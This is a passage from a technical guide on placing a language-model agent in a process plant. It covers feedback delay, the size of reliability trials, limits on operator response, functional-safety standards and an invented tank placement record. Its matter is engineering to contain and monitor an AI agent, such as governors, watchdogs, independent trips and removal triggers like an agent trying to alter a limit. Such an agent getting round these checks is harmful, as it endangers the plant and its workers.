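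| Frequent filter intervention | A target too close to a limit, an outdated limit in the prompt, or old readings | Whether the requests would have passed when the agent's readings were fresh |
| Growing use of the fallback | Longer prompts, a busier server, a new model version, or badly formatted answers | Whether answers arrive late or fail the checks |
| A setpoint that never changes | A frozen sensor, a deadband that is too wide, or a trigger that has failed | Whether a deliberate small disturbance produces a new decision |

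The length of a slow oscillation can help identify the delay. At the stability limit given earlier for an agent that corrects a fixed fraction of the error, data that is *d* periods old produces one full swing every 4*d* + 2 calls. A six-call swing therefore suggests data one period old, and a ten-call swing suggests data two periods old. If the design assumed fresh data, some part of the loop is slower than the engineers thought.

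### How many decisions a trial needs

If an agent makes an error with probability *p* at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below a chosen limit, this chance must be at most 5% at the limit:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the trial needs 29,956 decisions without an error, or 21 days at one a minute. Allowing one error raises this to about 47,400 decisions, or 33 days. The engineers have to choose the trial's length in advance, because extending a failed trial until it passes gives less than 95% confidence.

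An agent that makes ten decisions a second would finish its trial in 50 minutes, but an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow about 31,500 errors a year in operation. At one decision a minute, the same rate would allow about 53.

The limit should therefore be set in errors per year. Showing that an agent makes fewer than one error a year takes three years of operation without an error, however often it makes decisions. Few operators would wait that long, so the checks beneath the agent have to provide most of the safety. If a filter misses one bad decision in 100, independently of the agent, the 53 errors a year become about one every two years. But if a faulty gauge misleads both the agent and the filter, the filter may miss every error.

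The trial also needs a way to judge whether each decision was an error. Reviewing 30,000 decisions at two minutes each would take a person 1,000 hours, so software has to judge most of them, for example by predicting whether the setpoint would break a limit. The trial then measures only the errors that this software can recognise.

### Why the decisions are not independent

Two prompts sent a minute apart contain almost the same readings, so a model that misreads the first will probably misread the second. Suppose conditions in a plant change about every six hours, and each six-hour period counts as one test, which the agent passes only if it gets everything right. The 21-day trial then contains only 84 independent tests. Passing all 84 shows that the agent fails in fewer than 3.5% of conditions, which is a much weaker guarantee than 1 in 10,000. A trial in June also doesn't test how the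 agent handles winter problems such as frozen pipes.

Reliability engineers have known about this problem for decades. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites a 1996 paper on correlated failures in process-control software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) address it with Bayesian methods, which combine test results with earlier confidence in the software. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a cautious version of this approach can reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount, but only if engineers already have good reason to trust the car. They rarely have good reason to trust a new language model before testing it.

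Alternatively, engineers can count different situations as well as decisions. If an agent handles 59 independently chosen simulated disturbances without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of disturbances of that kind.

Any change to the model, the prompt or the reasoning effort restarts the count, because test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes. A new model may be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. If the provider changes a hosted model every two weeks, a 21-day trial can never finish. Where possible, the operator should keep the old version in control while the new one completes its own shadow run.

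### What a human supervisor can catch

Safety engineers limit how much they rely on a human operator to reduce risk. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, allows an alarm that relies on an operator's response to count as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. Anyone claiming a larger reduction has to meet the requirements for a safety instrumented system.

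The operator also needs enough time to respond. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, allow 5 minutes for deciding what to do in a simple process and 10 in a complex one (an IPL is an independent protection layer). They say the total response time allowed should be at most half the process safety time, but more than 5 minutes for work in the control room and more than 10 if someone has to go to the equipment. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, cite a stricter industry guideline of 20 to 30 minutes. Their simulated distillation column scenarios fell well short of it.

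Suppose an alarm sounds when a tank is 75% full and the level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute. The tank overflows 12.5 minutes later. Under Bridges and colleagues' rule, half of that time is just enough for a response from the control room, but not for one that requires walking to a valve. Neither response meets the stricter guideline. If the level rises twice as fast, the operator can't count as protection under either rule.

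Trained operators can respond quickly to familiar alarms. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies with no failures. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, depending on the alarm. If the drills were independent, the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. But the examiner handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether the operator would have noticed it.

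An agent's mistakes are harder to catch because a permitted but wrong setpoint may not set off an alarm, and a fluent explanation may make it look reasonable. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for responses that require an operator to diagnose a novel fault. They also don't expect an operator who made an error to correct it later. By the same reasoning, an operator who has approved a bad setpoint shouldn't count as the protection against it.

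Operators perform worse when requests are frequent. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes simulator experiments in which professional operators took 19 to 26 seconds per alarm. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, that is up to 13 minutes of work, and a queue formed. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) tested 25 operators and found that their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) tested students and found a severe drop in performance between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes.

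These are upper limits, because the operators had no other work. Under industry guidelines, two alarms in ten minutes are manageable and five are probably excessive. An agent that asks for approval every five minutes would reach the manageable number by itself. People are better at reviewing trends once a day and investigating the symptoms in the table than at catching individual bad decisions.

### How functional-safety standards treat AI

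IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Its second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The most detailed guidance is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which appears in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The technical report classifies AI into levels by how a safety system uses it. The examples below apply these levels to a language-model agent.

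| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions in a safety system | Deciding when to trip a tank's pumps |
| A2 | Works in a safety system without making its decisions | Diagnosing faults in the trip system |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | Writing the trip logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Choosing the inflow, which changes how often the level approaches the trip point |
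| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because engineers have separated it sufficiently | Summarising exported plant data |

The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods yet reduce the risk of class III enough. Deep-learning models probably fall into class II or III. A general language model with no proven bound on its errors fits class III best, and the report offers an accepted route for that class only at level D.

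An agent that chooses setpoints is normally at level C. Engineers can bring it closer to level D by designing the protection system as if the agent will choose the worst permitted setpoint at every call. The agent then can't place more demand on the protection system than they planned for. The safety assessor still has to judge whether this separation is sufficient.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* covers class I algorithms, but covers class II algorithms only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. The software part adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating tests after a change (IEC, 2026).

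TS 22440 is still in development. The comment period for its examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. According to the summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the requirements will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is the arrangement an agent with a governor and an independent trip system needs.

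### A placement record for one tank

The record below uses the tank from earlier sections, with invented test results. Levels are percentages of the tank's height, and flows are percentage points per minute.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plant | Inflow 0 to 4, normal outflow 2; pumps trip at 90%; overflow at 100% |
| Agent's job | Choose the inflow that follows the planned level, between 30% and 70%, using delivery notes that a level controller can't read |
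| Worst event | The outlet pump stops at a level of 70% with an inflow of 4 |
| Deadline | 5 minutes to reach 90%, less 1 minute to close the valve: 4 minutes |
| Response time | Slowest in fault tests 36 seconds; software abandons a call after 40 |
| Reaction time | With a call every 60 seconds, at most 100 seconds, or 220 if two calls in a row fail |
| Stability | After one lost call, the flow can depend on data three periods old, so the agent may correct at most 10% of the level error a minute |
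| Variation | Largest jump in replay 1.0; software allows 2 per decision |
| Governor | Assumes the outlet could stop at any moment; level + 5.5 × inflow must stay at or below 87.5 |
| Expiry and watchdog | Answers expire 60 seconds after the measurement; the watchdog runs out after 5 minutes without an accepted decision |
| Fallback | Close the inlet; a separate switch stops the outlet pump at 10% |
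| Protection | An independent system trips the pumps; the agent has no access to it |
| Human supervisor | Reviews results daily; doesn't count as protection, because the level can rise from the 75% alarm to overflow in just over 6 minutes |
| Evidence | 30,000 shadow decisions without a predicted breach of a limit, 59 simulated disturbances without a failure, and every fault in the injection table |
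| Version | Fixed model, prompt, settings and hardware; any change means new trials |
| Slow the agent down if | The fallback takes over more than once a week, over 1% of calls time out, or the governor reduces over 2% of requests |
| Remove the agent if | A bad decision gets past the governor, daily test prompts reveal an unannounced change, the agent tries to alter a limit, or it does no better than a level controller after three months |

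If this agent were called only every ten minutes, its worst reaction time would be 10 minutes and 40 seconds, far beyond the deadline. It would therefore have to propose only a target level and leave a conventional controller to choose the inflow and respond when the pump stops.
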